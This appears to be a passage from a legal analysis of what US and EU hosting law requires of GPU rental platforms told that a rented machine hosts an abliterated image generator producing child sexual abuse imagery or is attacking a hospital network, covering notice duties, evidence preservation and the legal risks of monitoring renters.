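Suppose a researcher writes to a platform to report that one of its rented machines is running a public website where visitors can use an abliterated image model to make realistic sexual images of children. The researcher gives the machine's IP address and the time of the visit, and describes what the site produced without attaching any images.

| | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
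| Before the notice | No duty to look | No general duty to look, but a duty to provide a way to submit notices |
| After the notice | Report the apparent offence and preserve the report's contents | Act quickly against the content, give the renter reasons, and inform the authorities if someone's safety is at risk |
| If the platform ignores it | Fines for a knowing and wilful failure to report, and possible prosecution or civil claims | Loss of the hosting exemption, and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
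| What no court appears to have decided | Whether an unverified email about a rented GPU gives the platform actual knowledge | Whether wholly artificial images involve a threat to a person's safety under Article 18 |

Hosting law handles this kind of case well. The site is public, so a stranger can find it and the platform can confirm it exists without entering the rented machine. The researcher's description is specific enough to report, and an employee should not need to generate more images to check it.

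A web host can delete one picture from a page, but a GPU platform would probably have to disconnect the whole machine. That would be reasonable if the renter built the site for misuse. But if an honest design company runs the site and one visitor gets around its filter, the company can block that visitor within minutes.

In the US, ignoring the researcher could also lead to a lawsuit. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), a federal appeals court let two victims pursue a claim that Twitter had failed to report abuse material promptly. The judges held that Section 230 did not block the claim, because the duty to report is separate from deciding what to publish. The case concerned a video of real victims, so someone whose face appeared in an artificial image would have to show that the same reasoning applied.

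### A complaint about a cyberattack

Suppose a hospital's security team tells a GPU platform that one of its rented machines is trying to break into the hospital's network. Nobody outside the platform can see whether a model is involved. The prompts, tools and stolen files are on the machine, and there is no web page to take down.

| | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | No duty to look | No general duty to look |
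| After the notice | No general duty to disconnect the machine or report the renter | A duty to inform the authorities if the platform is a host and suspects a threat to life or safety |
| If the platform ignores it | Possible claims for negligence or aiding the attack, with *Taamneh* as a strong defence | Possible fines for failing to report, and liability if national law provides for it |
| What no court appears to have decided | Whether a warning about a specific machine creates a duty to the victim | Whether an attack run from a rented GPU counts as hosted illegal content |

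In the US, a GPU platform that receives a letter reporting an attack on a hospital has fewer legal duties than a platform that receives a copyright notice about a pirated film, even though a hospital attack can kill people. Contracts let platforms suspend attackers but don't require them to. A legislature that wanted to extend web hosting rules to GPU rental could start with a duty to investigate credible reports of an ongoing attack.

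The EU's Article 18 works better for the hospital, because an attack on its systems can threaten patients' lives. Article 18 would not cover most phishing or the theft of a company's designs. Cloud companies are also subject to NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, but it mainly requires them to protect their own services and report incidents that affect those services.

To check the complaint, the platform can compare the hospital's logs with its own records of outgoing connections. If the addresses and times match, the platform knows the machine contacted the hospital, and it hasn't had to read any prompts. It can't tell an attacker from a consultant the hospital hired to test its security, so it should ask the hospital to confirm that it didn't authorise a test. Someone could also send a false complaint to knock a competitor offline. Copyright law penalises knowing misrepresentations in takedown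 notices and lets the customer object, and a rule for complaints about attacks would need similar safeguards.

Switching off the machine could destroy evidence. On many rented machines, the contents of the GPU's memory are lost when the power goes off, and ending the rental may delete the disk too. The platform could instead cut the network connection and leave the machine running, which would stop the attack and preserve the memory's contents. In the US, investigators can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, with one extension, while they seek a warrant or court order. The platform or the hospital would need to tell investigators about the attack quickly so that they can do this.

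### Harms that nobody can report

A notice to the platform can come too late to stop an attack, because the intruder may already have copied a hospital's files. Removing a listing for counterfeit handbags after a notice still prevents later sales, since the listing could otherwise keep selling them for weeks.

Nobody is likely to report a private conversation about a pathogen, so a rule that requires platforms to act only after receiving notice would not address the harm that most worries many supporters of monitoring. Platforms with a general duty to search would find few such conversations unless they read everyone's prompts.

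The copyright rule on repeat infringers is easier to apply to GPU platforms. Cox's system of warnings, suspensions and phone calls would suit a platform whose renters have trouble with their own users, but 13 chances would be far too many for a renter who attacks hospitals himself. Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule would let a provider sign up a customer who admits that another company cut him off for piracy. GPU rental platforms often won't know about a ban, because a banned renter can open a new account without mentioning it.

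### Does looking make a platform safer?

Congress and the EU both tried to avoid punishing companies for voluntarily looking for misuse. Section 230 protects good-faith removal, and under Article 7 of the DSA, a host doesn't lose its liability exemption merely because it investigates in good faith on its own initiative. But a platform that finds abuse images may have to report them, and one that finds a counterfeiter or an attacker can no longer claim it was unaware.

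A platform could try to avoid this by making sure it never learns of misuse. Ochoa describes the Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness in patent law, which requires a company to believe that wrongdoing is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A platform that uses confidential computing for every customer probably doesn't meet that test, because it has a good security reason for doing so and doesn't suspect any particular renter. A platform that deleted its connection records after receiving a detailed complaint would be much more likely to meet it. Bernstein and colleagues think *Cox* may weaken the doctrine in trademark cases, but a platform would be unwise to rely on that yet.

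A record of modest enforcement can help in court. Holland & Knight points out that Cox's warnings and suspensions helped show that it did not intend infringement, even though it terminated very few accounts. Cox could warn and suspend subscribers without inspecting what they sent or received.

Reading content brings more legal risk, since it can breach privacy statutes and make a platform the controller of the data it scans. Greenberg Traurig's treatise *E-Commerce and Internet Law* lists a further US protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects certain monitoring for security threats, but a company needs written consent to monitor someone else's system. The act also expired in September 2025 and Congress revived it only temporarily, so it is a poor basis for a permanent programme.

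A platform's safest course under present law is probably to answer complaints, check them against its existing records, and act on those that prove valid. Searching every machine adds little legal protection, and a platform that ignores what it finds is worse off than if it had not searched.
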